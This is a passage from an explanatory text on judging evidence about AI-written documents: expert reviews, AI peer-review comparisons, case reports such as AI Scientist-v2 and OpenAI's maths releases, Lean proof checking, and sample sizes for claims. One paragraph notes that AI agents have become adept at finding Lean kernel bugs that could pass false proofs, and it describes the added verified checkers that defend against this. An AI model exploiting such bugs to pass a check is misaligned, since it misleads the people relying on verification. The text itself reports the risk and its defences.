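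Such a test is affordable. Suppose an evaluator pairs 20 AI-written novels with 20 little-known human ones of similar genre and length, and three people read both books in each pair. At six hours per book, this takes 720 hours, or $36,000 at $50 an hour. If most readers preferred the same type of book, AI or human, in 15 of the 20 pairs, the sign test would give a p-value of 0.04. The evaluator should also ask readers to note where they would have stopped if they weren't being paid, since paid readers will finish books that others would abandon.

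## Written expert reviews as evidence

In a written expert review, the reviewer states what a document achieves and where it fails, cites the relevant passages, and uses them to support a conclusion about what the model can do. Preference votes don't supply these reasons. If most readers preferred an AI-written novel to a human one, an evaluator still wouldn't know what the model had done well. The model might have sustained a plot for 300 pages, or the human novel might have been dull.

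If an expert gives a report only a score, such as 8 out of 10, nobody else can tell whether it reflects the analysis or the tidy layout, or what the expert would have to learn to change it. Scores are easier to average than written reviews, which makes them better for ranking twenty models. With only two or three documents, though, an average provides little information, and the expert's reasons usually provide more.

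### The parts of the argument

Suppose a model writes a literature review on whether free school breakfasts improve pupils' test results. The studies conflict, and on pages 14 to 17 the model explains why. The studies that found large gains compared pupils who chose to attend with pupils who didn't, while the studies that assigned schools at random found little improvement. A reviewer cites this passage and concludes that the model can synthesise research.

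Truong and Koyejo (2025), in the textbook *AI Measurement Science*, set out arguments of this kind using a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The data are what the reviewer observed, and the claim is the conclusion. The warrant is the rule that links them, in this case that a writer who can explain conflicting results by differences in study design can synthesise research. The backing is the evidence for that rule.

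University teachers rely on much the same rule when they mark students' work. Students who can explain such a conflict can usually handle the simpler parts too, such as reporting each study correctly. But a model could explain the conflict well and invent a study on the next page, so the reviewer needs separate evidence that the rule holds for models.

The reviewer also has to consider other ways the passage could have come about.

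| Part of the argument | What could be wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | One of the studies with large gains did assign schools at random | Read the studies |
| Rule | The model explains this conflict but misreads study designs elsewhere | Review other passages and other documents |
| Rival explanation: memorised material | An earlier review made the same point and the model repeated it | Search earlier reviews, or set a topic whose studies appeared after the model's training |
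| Rival explanation: human help | The person running the model told it to look at study design | Read the full record of prompts and edits |
| Rival explanation: a lucky run | The model missed the point in 19 other attempts | Ask how many attempts there were, and review several |

Ruling out a rival explanation can matter more than finding another good passage. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can synthesise research. A model with this ability would produce a good synthesis 60% of the time, and one without it would do so 6% of the time by repeating an earlier review. Reading a good synthesis raises the reviewer's estimate to 81%. If the reviewer then searches earlier reviews and finds no match, the 6% falls to 1% and the estimate rises to 96%.

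If nobody helped the model and it didn't copy, even a lucky run supports an existence claim, though not a rate claim.

### From one passage to a claim about the model

Educational testing has a well-developed method for examining such arguments. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposes that anyone who interprets a test score should set out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the answers to the interpretation, then judge how plausible they are. On this view, validity belongs to the interpretation and not to the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt the method to AI benchmarks in four steps, which work equally well for a written review:

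1. Define the conclusion. The reviewer wants to claim that the model can write publishable literature reviews in education research.
2. List the conditions. The rest of the document must be as good as the cited passage, other attempts must be as good as this one, and the model must do as well on other topics in education. The reviewer's standard must also match what journals accept.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition. Suppose the reviewer finds that one section misreports two studies, that a second attempt also explains the conflict, and that nobody has tried another topic.
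4. Narrow the conclusion to fit. The evidence now supports the claim that the model can explain why studies of school breakfasts conflict, and that it did so in two attempts out of two. It doesn't support the claim about publishable reviews.

Kane compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge, since the conclusion fails if any one of them does. An argument can therefore be weak even when each step is fairly safe. If each of the four conditions has an 85% chance of holding given the ones before it, the conclusion has only a 52% chance. A reviewer with limited time should look for the weakest condition, which in this example is the untested one about other topics.

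Narrowing a claim can also make it defensible. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. When other researchers rebuilt its test set with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The old scores were therefore a good guide to which model was better, even though they overstated how accurate a model would be on new pictures.

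The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds, as Truong and Koyejo explain, that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. He rejects the idea that validity depends on the quality of an argument. Someone can argue persuasively and still be wrong about the cause. A reviewer can easily combine the two views, because memorised material, human help and luck are all alternative causes of a good passage that the argument has to rule out.

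### What 45 scientists made of expert reviews

Reviews are useful as evidence only if their criticisms are sound. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested this for 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. They split the journals' own peer reviews into individual criticisms and had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists judged all 2,960 criticisms, each assessing papers in their own subfield.

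The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. If so, they rated it as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they also decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Two scientists judged 908 of the criticisms. The work took 469 hours, an average of about seven minutes per verdict, including the time to read the paper.

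On these 908 criticisms, the two scientists agreed 85.8% of the time about correctness, but kappa was only 0.28. The published figures imply that both accepted 743 criticisms, both rejected 36, and they split on the other 129. Each scientist accepted about 89% on average, so two people who accepted 89% at random would agree with probability 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80%. Then

kappa = (0.858 − 0.803)/(1 − 0.803) = 0.28

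Kim and colleagues regard the low kappa as a known side effect of lopsided ratings and prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1. When most ratings are the same, AC1 uses a much lower estimate of chance agreement, about 20% here, which gives a value of 0.82. Both values are correct, and the high AC1 reflects that a second expert would usually give the same verdict. But kappa is the better guide for an evaluator who wants to know which criticisms are wrong, because when one scientist rejected a criticism, the other rejected it only 36% of the time.

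The scientists agreed on significance 59.9% of the time. Chance would produce about 42% agreement on this three-level scale, so kappa was 0.31, about the same as for correctness. The gap between 85.8% agreement on correctness and 59.9% on significance therefore overstates how much harder it is to agree on significance.

### How the AI reviews compared with the human ones

For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and worst human reviews. The table compares these with the AI reviews, averaged over papers.

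| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. GPT-5.2 leads by 11.6 points in the last column, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 20.3. The other two models' leads could easily be due to chance.

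The comparison probably favors the models. They were prompted to give at most five criticisms and leave out minor issues, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine and often included small corrections. A reviewer who reports only the most serious problems should have a higher share of significant criticisms, although Kim and colleagues consider the cap a stricter test for the AI reviewers. In total, the scientists gave full marks 544 times to criticisms from the best human reviewers and 259 times to criticisms from GPT-5.2. When they compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2 equal to or better than the best human on 48.6% of papers.

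The scientists could also recognise the AI criticisms, which followed a fixed format with quotations and comments. Memorisation is a possible explanation here too, because the papers appeared between 2020 and 2025 with public peer reviews, and the models may have seen some of this material in training even though the researchers blocked the publishers' websites. The three models are about a year old, so newer ones may do better.

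Perhaps the most important result for evaluators is that only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper. A capture-recapture estimate based on this overlap is that each reviewer finds about 26% of the faults and three together find about 59%. Both figures are probably too high because some faults are easier to find than others. A single expert review can therefore be accurate and still miss most of a document's faults.

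Adding AI reviewers helps less than adding human ones, because AI reviews overlap more. Kim and colleagues took two reviews of the same paper and paired each criticism in one with each criticism in the other. About 21% of the pairs made the same point when both reviews were by AI, compared with about 3% when both were by people. Still, 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. Many of the models' best contributions came from work people tend to skip, such as reading the submitted code. One scientist praised a model for reading the code and admitted to not doing so regularly because it takes so long.

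### Grading whether a report's reasoning holds up

A reviewer can also apply Toulmin's scheme to the reasoning in a document. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) had people compare pairs of AI-written research reports on eight criteria, including whether the report contradicts itself, whether its main claims have relevant evidence, and whether it explains how the evidence leads to the conclusion. The last two criteria come from Toulmin. The graders judged only the reasoning, so a report with false facts could still do well.

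One report estimated the share of China's households in each of several social classes, but the shares it stated added up to more than 100%. Another report, on laboratory equipment for breaking open cells, said that growth in the biomedical industry had raised demand, but never explained which kinds of laboratory work were growing or why they would need more of the equipment. A check of individual citations could easily miss both faults.

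Three graders judged each of 1,572 pairs, and the majority verdict usually stood. If there was no majority, or the disagreement seemed to reflect a real ambiguity, an expert read both reports, the criteria and the graders' written reasons. The expert then either chose the better-supported verdict or recorded which criteria were decisive and settled the disputed points. This method lets a single grader who notices a contradiction persuade the expert instead of being outvoted, but it works only if someone recognises that the disagreement matters.

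Graders earned about $28 per judged instance. Grading the dataset cost about $44,000 if that amount covered all three graders of a pair, or about $132,000 if each grader received it. Either way, each grading cost much less than in GDPval, where a first grading by a single expert cost about $86.

In a test on 200 pairs of reports, graders agreed 70% of the time when they simply chose the better-reasoned report, 79% when they used general criteria, and 82% when they used criteria written for each pair. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, rose from 0.37 to 0.67 and then 0.71. Part of this increase came from graders using the possible verdicts more evenly, which lowers the agreement expected by chance.

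The criteria may also have influenced the graders' judgments. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the specific criteria after seeing both reports, pointed graders to particular passages, and gave examples of good and bad reasoning. Graders who follow the same hints will agree more, even if the hints are wrong. Zhao and colleagues had graders check that the criteria were usable before applying them, but a second set of criteria from another model would be a better test.

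### Do reasons make judges more accurate?

ReportLogic provides some evidence that reasoning before giving a verdict does not make a model a better judge. It tested four models on three sets of reports, with and without their "thinking" modes, which let a model work through a problem at length before answering. With thinking on, agreement with the human verdicts rose in five of the 12 comparisons and fell in seven. Eleven of the changes were smaller than five percentage points, and the other was a drop from 74% to 42% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set.

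But judges in both modes were prompted to give a decision and a short justification for each of the eight criteria before the overall verdict. The test therefore shows that extra thinking added little when judges were already writing down their reasons, but not whether writing them down helps.

Reasoning could even make a model miss a fault. When Zhao and colleagues removed the step that linked evidence to a conclusion, or broke the connection between neighbouring sentences, OpenAI's o3 often failed to mark the damaged report down. They suggest that models built for reasoning fill in the missing step themselves. GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, missed fewer of these faults, so the problem may be specific to o3.

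Kim and colleagues tested models as judges of criticisms and report that they came close to the level of agreement between two scientists. On correctness, Claude Opus 4.7's agreement rate was 87.9%, compared with 85.8% between the scientists. This result is less impressive than it seems, because the scientists accepted so many of the criticisms that a judge who approved every one would have agreed with them at least 89% of the time.

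Evaluators can also show a model's critique to a human grader. The clearest evidence that this helps comes from DeepFact, where experts checked claims much more accurately after reading AI fact-checkers' verdicts and reasons. However, most of the test claims were false, so a critic that objected to everything would also have been right most of the time. In 2025, the machine-learning conference ICLR ran a much larger randomised trial, covering more than 20,000 peer reviews, in which a model gave reviewers feedback on their drafts. The feedback was meant to make their comments more specific, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

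The benefit of critiques depends on how many documents are flawed. Suppose a grader working alone catches 60% of seriously flawed reports and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones, while a grader with critiques catches 85% but wrongly fails 15%. If half the reports are flawed, critiques raise accuracy from 78% to 85%. If only a tenth are flawed, critiques lower it from 92% to 85%, because most reports are sound and the grader now fails more of them. A trial of critiques should therefore include plenty of sound documents.

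### Can a review rationalise a first impression?

A fluent writer can defend almost any verdict. An expert who enjoys the opening of a report may decide that it is good, then collect passages that support this view. The review will look as if the expert reasoned from the evidence, even though the verdict came first. There is some evidence that model judges also fit their detailed ratings to an overall impression. When Zhao and colleagues damaged one aspect of a report, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 tended to lower their ratings of unrelated aspects too.

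The usual reply is that other people can check the reasons, however the reviewer arrived at them. A score of 6 out of 10 gives them no specific claim to correct. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution in China for failing to correct a known bias in climate models. An expert answered that the paper describes such a correction in lines 489 to 496. In another case, GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the detail was missing but disagreed that the paper should have included it, because the research centre CERN keeps such material internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it.

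Checking is less reliable than this reply suggests, since the scientists often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. Citing passages may help. The AI criticisms came with quotations, and when one scientist rejected one of them, the other also rejected it 54% of the time, compared with 20% for human criticisms. But the models' mistakes may simply have been more obvious.

A more serious limitation is that a reader can check only the reasons the reviewer wrote down. A reviewer who likes a report can cite ten real strengths and leave out the invented figure that the report's conclusion depends on. Every reason will check out, but the verdict will be wrong. The best protection is a second expert who reads the whole document before seeing the first review, then tries to refute the review's verdict. Evaluators can also remove the verdict from a review and ask another expert what conclusion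 the cited passages support. If the two verdicts differ, the original probably rests on something the reviewer didn't write down.

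## Single demonstrations and case reports

Much of the publicity about AI systems concerns a single output, such as a research paper that passed peer review or a proof of an old conjecture. The developer usually publishes it with an account of how it was made, much as a doctor writes a case report on one unusual patient. If the model did produce the document, and it is as good as it seems, this shows that the model can produce work of that quality. Readers still need to know how many attempts the developer made, who chose the output, how much people helped, and whether the result was already known.

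### What one success leaves open

A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a chance of over 99% in 500. The published document looks the same however many attempts were made. Even a success on the only attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. Attempts can also be very cheap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts the cost of Agent Laboratory, a system that reviews literature, runs experiments and writes up the results, at about $2.33 per paper. At that price, a developer could generate 100 papers for about $233 and publish the best one.

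Making many attempts can undermine even an existence claim if the quality check is unreliable. Suppose reviewers wrongly pass 2% of bad papers. A model that can't write a good paper has a 2% chance of having a paper pass in a single attempt, but a 98% chance of having at least one pass in 200. A pass is therefore strong evidence of ability if the developer submitted one paper, but almost no evidence if it submitted 200.

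A result can also be correct but already known. An OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The model had shown a useful ability to find existing papers, rather than an ability to prove theorems.

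### Five AI research systems

AI research systems differ widely in how much of the evidence behind them depends on people's choices. *ChemCrow* (2023) describes a chemistry assistant with 18 software tools. Google's system in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) proposes hypotheses for a goal that a scientist describes in ordinary language. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) and AI Scientist-v2 produce machine-learning papers. The fifth system is Kosmos. The table draws mainly on the comparison in *Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks*.

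| System | What people judged | Who judged it | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemCrow | Answers to 14 tasks, apparently one attempt at each | Expert chemists, alongside a model judge | The tasks and the tools |
| Co-Scientist | Outputs for goals from a set of 15, plus three hypotheses tested in the laboratory | Biomedical experts, then experiments | The goals and expert guidance |
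| Agent Laboratory | 15 papers, from five questions and three models | Human reviewers, alongside a model judge | The research questions |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Three manuscripts | A workshop's peer reviewers | The choice of ideas and manuscripts |
| Kosmos | Seven discoveries | Scientists working with the developers | The objectives and datasets |

ChemCrow's developers compared it with GPT-4 on 14 tasks. In a sign test, a system has to win at least 12 of them to reach the usual significance threshold, since 11 wins give a p-value of 0.057. The developers also chose the tasks, and a system with a tool for finding molecules that act in similar ways will naturally do well on a task that involves finding them. The results therefore show that the tools can help with work of this kind, but not how often they would help a chemist with different problems.

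Agent Laboratory's 15 papers are a small sample for comparing the underlying models, because each model wrote only five. As shown earlier, even five wins out of five isn't statistically significant.

Co-Scientist has better evidence because its developers ran laboratory tests of drugs it had proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and the result of such a test doesn't depend on whether a hypothesis sounds plausible. They also ranked its output on 203 research goals automatically, but that ranking shows only which hypotheses the judge rated as more plausible. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) uses the system as an example of how narrow a claim based on the laboratory results should be: it generated candidates that experiments on cells supported, in a setting where experts guided the work. The results don't show that the drugs would help patients, that most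 of the system's proposals would pass the same test, or that the system chose better than a specialist would have. If half the drugs a specialist would have picked also kill the cells, a drug from the system that does so is weak evidence of unusual insight. The missing comparison would take fairly little extra work, since the laboratory could test some of the specialist's picks at the same time.

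Three of the seven Kosmos discoveries reproduced findings from manuscripts that the system couldn't access. This is a good way to rule out copying, and it gives the evaluator a known answer to check against. But someone who knows the finding may unintentionally steer the system towards it when choosing the dataset and wording the objective. It would also help to know how many other hidden findings the system failed to reproduce.

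The other four discoveries were new contributions, although two of them used new methods to support existing findings. Collaborating scientists checked the reasoning, code and citations but didn't run their own experiments to reproduce the results. The four therefore support a weaker claim than the three reproduced findings do. About 79% of the individual statements checked in Kosmos reports held up, so such accounts probably contain some mistakes.

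### How AI Scientist-v2 got a paper past reviewers

AI Scientist-v2 comes from the Japanese company Sakana AI and several academic partners. To test it, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at the ICLR conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invites negative results and unexpected findings. The manuscripts came about in four steps:

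1. The researchers gave the system the workshop's theme, and it proposed about 20 ideas. They then asked for more practical topics, such as agriculture and public health, and got about 20 more.
2. They picked three of the 40 ideas, two from the first batch and one from the second, for their fit with the theme and their potential interest.
3. The system worked through each idea several times from different random starting points. Each run included the code, experiments, analysis and writing, and ended in a complete manuscript.
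4. The researchers read the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea.

Nobody edited the code, results or text. Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. They argue that selecting manuscripts isn't human involvement in the science, and that they could have skipped it by submitting everything. This is a fair defence of the claim that the system wrote the paper by itself, but in making it they also concede that the three manuscripts weren't typical of what the system writes.

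The workshop received 43 submissions, including these three. Reviewers knew that some papers might come from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, for an average of 6.33. This put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions and above the acceptance threshold. The other two scored lower, and the workshop didn't accept them. The researchers had agreed in advance with the organisers to withdraw any successful paper after the review.

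### What one acceptance in three says about a rate

Yamada and colleagues state that they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives peer review, not how often it does so. Their result supports the claim that it can. Quoting "one in three" as the system's success rate is a different claim, which the experiment wasn't designed to test.

Three results would say little about a rate even if they were a random sample, since one success in three is compatible with anything from 6% to 79%. The selection makes the figure harder still to interpret. Suppose there were five runs for each idea. If the researchers always recognised the manuscript most likely to succeed, an acceptance rate of one in three for the chosen manuscripts could correspond to a rate of only about 8% for single runs, because

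1 − (1 − 0.08)⁵ ≈ 0.34

If their choice was no better than chance, the rate for single runs would also be one in three. Neither figure would apply to the system's ideas in general, because the three ideas were selected from 40.

The result doesn't show that the system was worse than people either. According to Yamada and colleagues, workshops typically accept 60% to 80% of submissions. At a 70% acceptance rate, three human submissions would get at most one acceptance about 22% of the time.

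### Peer review as a test

A blind test by reviewers who do this work anyway is much better evidence than the developer's own opinion. A model judge built by the developers graded the papers from Sakana AI's previous system, AI Scientist-v1. That judge predicted a conference's real decisions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) of about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Human reviewers scored about 66% in a similar comparison, which shows how noisy peer review is.

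At a workshop that accepts most submissions, this noise could easily produce one acceptance in three submissions. If the workshop accepts 40% of papers with serious faults, three such papers have a 78% chance of getting at least one acceptance.

The accepted paper did have serious faults. It reported that penalizing abrupt changes inside a neural network did not help the network combine familiar parts in new ways. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, so the network may have seen many of the test questions during training. One caption described a graph incorrectly, and another graph contradicted the text.

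Yamada and colleagues report no criticism of these problems from the reviewers, who asked for a clearer explanation of the idea, more types of network and more tasks. The paper also misleadingly suggested that the penalty acted on the network's internal state, when it acted on the network's inputs. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake when describing the penalty. One of the reviewers who gave it a 6 chose a confidence level indicating that they may well have misunderstood central parts of the paper.

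The acceptance therefore shows that the system could write a paper that experienced readers considered good enough for a workshop, but it is weaker evidence that the research was sound. The researchers were more cautious than the headlines. They judged the paper a borderline acceptance for the workshop and thought none of the three papers met the standard of a leading conference. The test took place in early 2025, and current models are far stronger, so the result is now mainly useful as an example of method.

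### Ten proofs, then 722 papers

The most prominent case reports of 2026 are in mathematics. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. According to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on noze's company blog, each result came with a proof in Lean, and OpenAI put the total computing cost at about $2,000.

A month later, people were still guessing at the number of failures. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics social network Mathstodon, relayed an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten solutions, which would be a success rate of 2%. If the $2,000 covers only the successful runs and the failures were equally expensive, each solution would have cost about $10,000 instead of $200. The success rate and cost don't affect whether the proofs are correct, but they would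 matter to a mathematician deciding whether to try the model on a problem.

OpenAI gave even less information in September, when it announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a newer model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. It published the papers about two weeks later, and until then outsiders could check neither the solutions nor the number of failures.

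The October release of 722 papers was much more informative, because OpenAI also disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems to get results on 372. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

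This partly answers the objection in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate or the procedure. Outsiders now have an overall failure rate, but they still don't know how the model was trained, which matters for Marcus's other question, whether the ability extends beyond mathematics.

The overall rate also combines problems that may differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose 1,000 of the problems were fairly accessible, and the model made progress on 31% of those and 2% of the other 3,000. It would have made progress on 370 of the 4,000 problems, or about 9%, but a mathematician with a problem like those in the harder group should expect 2%. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, perhaps on a different collection of problems.

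Averages can also exclude the most famous results. One of the 722 papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues report that this result didn't come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. The best-known result in the release is therefore weak evidence of what a user could expect from one prompt.

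The papers aren't independent of each other either. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew all failed because of one sign error. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in the first paper, and the other two depended on that paper's construction. Another paper answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can always determine if an equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either could invalidate it too.

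Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but this counts only what people noticed within a day. By 10 October, another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Estimating the true error rate among the papers without Lean proofs will depend on how many of them mathematicians read closely.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. About 45% of the 722 papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The code should remove almost all doubt about correctness, but a reader first has to confirm several things.

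The formal statement has to match the claim in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, although nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it even though the paper's claim had not been proved.

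For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary that appears in the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. If the same proportion applies to all papers with code, a computer has checked the main result of at most about 39% of the release.

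Comparing the two statements is sometimes quick. The formal statement of the zeta function result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. At the other extreme, the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

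Someone other than the developer should also run the code. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could confirm that the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. The reader should also check for extra assumptions, since Lean lets an author declare a statement as an axiom instead of proving it. A single command lists the axioms a proof uses.

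Finally, Lean's own core checking program, the kernel, had bugs that could have let false proofs through, and AI agents have become good at finding them. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026), who created Lean, reports that it now comes with four additional checkers. Users can run a proof through all of them, so a false proof would have to exploit a bug in every checker to pass. One of these checkers, con-leche, has its own proof of consistency, which Claude wrote under close human supervision.

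*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how the mathematical community used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Breitner supervised the work on the checker and has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

Once a proof passes these tests, it supports the existence claim equally well whether it came from the first attempt or the four-thousandth. A workshop that reviews 200 bad papers will probably accept a few, but Lean would almost certainly reject 200 bad proofs. The success rate still depends on the number of attempts, and Lean has no record of the ones that failed.

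### Correct results of unknown importance

Lean also doesn't measure how important a theorem is. One of the OpenAI papers describes a slightly faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which engineers constantly use to split signals into frequencies. The improvement is so small that Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he still expects some to have practical value once mathematicians understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere.

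In an early attempt to measure importance, Leech and colleagues count 90 of the results among the top 500 open problems in mathematics, but AI models drew up that ranking. They rate at least three results as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. A better sign is whether other researchers build on a result. A follow-up to the zeta function paper appeared within days, but for most of the 372 problems this evidence will take years to collect. Until then, a written expert review is probably the best guide to a result's importance.

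Mathematical papers, too, are judged on more than correctness. In August 2026, experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over its recent proofs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). The company replied that it met the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. A Lean check can't settle that dispute because it only verifies that a proof is correct.

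### What a case report should disclose

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, based at the Institute for Advanced Study, surveyed the mathematical community and received over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) gives one of the most detailed lists of what developers should publish. For every result, it asks for the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks developers to explain how they chose the problems and to report how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

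Most of this applies equally well to market reports or novels. At a minimum, a case report should disclose:

- how many tasks the developer tried and how many runs the model made on each, including the failures
- the rule for choosing the tasks and the published output, who applied it, and whether they had set it before seeing the results
- everything people contributed, including the idea, the data, hints in the prompts, edits and laboratory work
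- the total cost, with the failed attempts and the human hours included
- the full logs, with all prompts, intermediate results and the model's first version of the document.

The logs let outsiders check the other four items. They might find, for example, that a person pointed out the key step halfway through. Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks also recommends releasing the logs, along with the code, to prevent developers from showing only their best outputs.

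The October release meets some of these standards. OpenAI consulted AGMAI and published the number of problems and the average computing effort. But Leech and colleagues found prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of the results, while AGMAI asks for them with every result. Companies may be reluctant to publish full logs because competitors could use them to train models. Companies could instead let independent experts inspect the logs in confidence and report their findings.

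Logs of the successful runs don't prove that the developer counted every failure. The developer can make the count more credible by publishing the list of tasks and the number of planned runs before starting. If the tasks have to stay secret, it can deposit the list with an outside body and release it with the results.

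## What counts as enough evidence for which claim

A developer can disclose every attempt and still draw a conclusion that the attempts don't support. Suppose a government ministry has a model write ten 80-page policy reports, each on a different question picked at random from those the ministry answered last year. Three experts read every report without knowing that a model wrote it, and each decides whether the ministry could publish it unchanged. Four reports get all three approvals, three get two, and three get one or none. At about 30,000 words per report, this takes roughly 60 hours of reading.

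### Four claims from ten reports

An existence claim needs one good document, a record showing that the model produced it without undisclosed help, and a quality check that bad work rarely passes. Suppose three experts judge each report, and each expert wrongly approves one bad report in ten. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will approve a given bad report 2.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one report in a batch of ten bad ones wins majority approval is 25%. If approval must be unanimous, that chance falls to 1%.

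Experts share blind spots, though. If 5% of bad reports contain a fault that none of the three would recognise, at least one report in a bad batch will get unanimous approval about 40% of the time. Four or more will get it only about one time in a thousand, so the ministry has good evidence that the model can write a publishable report. The main remaining danger is a fault that the model repeats in every report, such as a wrong method of adjusting costs for inflation. A fourth expert with a different background could look for such a fault by trying to refute a report that the other three approved.

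A claim about a success rate needs an interval and the results of every attempt, on tasks that fairly represent the ones the claim covers. The model succeeded on seven of ten reports when success meant majority approval (Wilson interval 40% to 89%), and on four when it meant unanimous approval (17% to 69%). The ministry should therefore choose the standard before anyone starts grading. Even showing that the model succeeds more often than not would require nine successes in ten to reach the 0.05 threshold in a one-sided test. Estimating a rate near 70% to within ten points either way would require about 80 reports, or 480 hours of reading with three experts per report.

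The ten reports can't show that this model is better than another, because there are no other reports to compare them with. Old results for another model wouldn't help much. If an earlier model had won majority approval for four reports out of ten on different questions, the difference from this model's seven would have a p-value of 0.37. A better test would give both models the same questions and have the same experts compare the reports side by side. With ten questions, the experts would have to prefer the same model on at least nine for the result to be significant. A model that experts would prefer on 80% of questions has only a 38% chance of reaching that threshold, but with 20 questions its chance of a significant result rises to 80%.

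Claiming that a system does not make a particular error requires far more documents. As with the ten legal briefs earlier, finding no invented statistics in ten reports is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, assuming the experts notice every invented statistic. If the three experts together would miss half of the affected reports, the limit rises to 52%.

The ten reports are equally weak evidence that the model can't do something. Suppose the three rejected reports were the only ones that required a cost estimate. Three failures in three attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, and the ministry used only one prompt and gave the model no spreadsheet. Claiming that the model lacks an ability or doesn't make a certain error therefore requires many attempts, a check that reliably recognises the success or the error, and a serious effort to prove the claim wrong. That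 effort means trying to get the model to succeed at the task or to make the error, for example by asking it for statistics that don't exist.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

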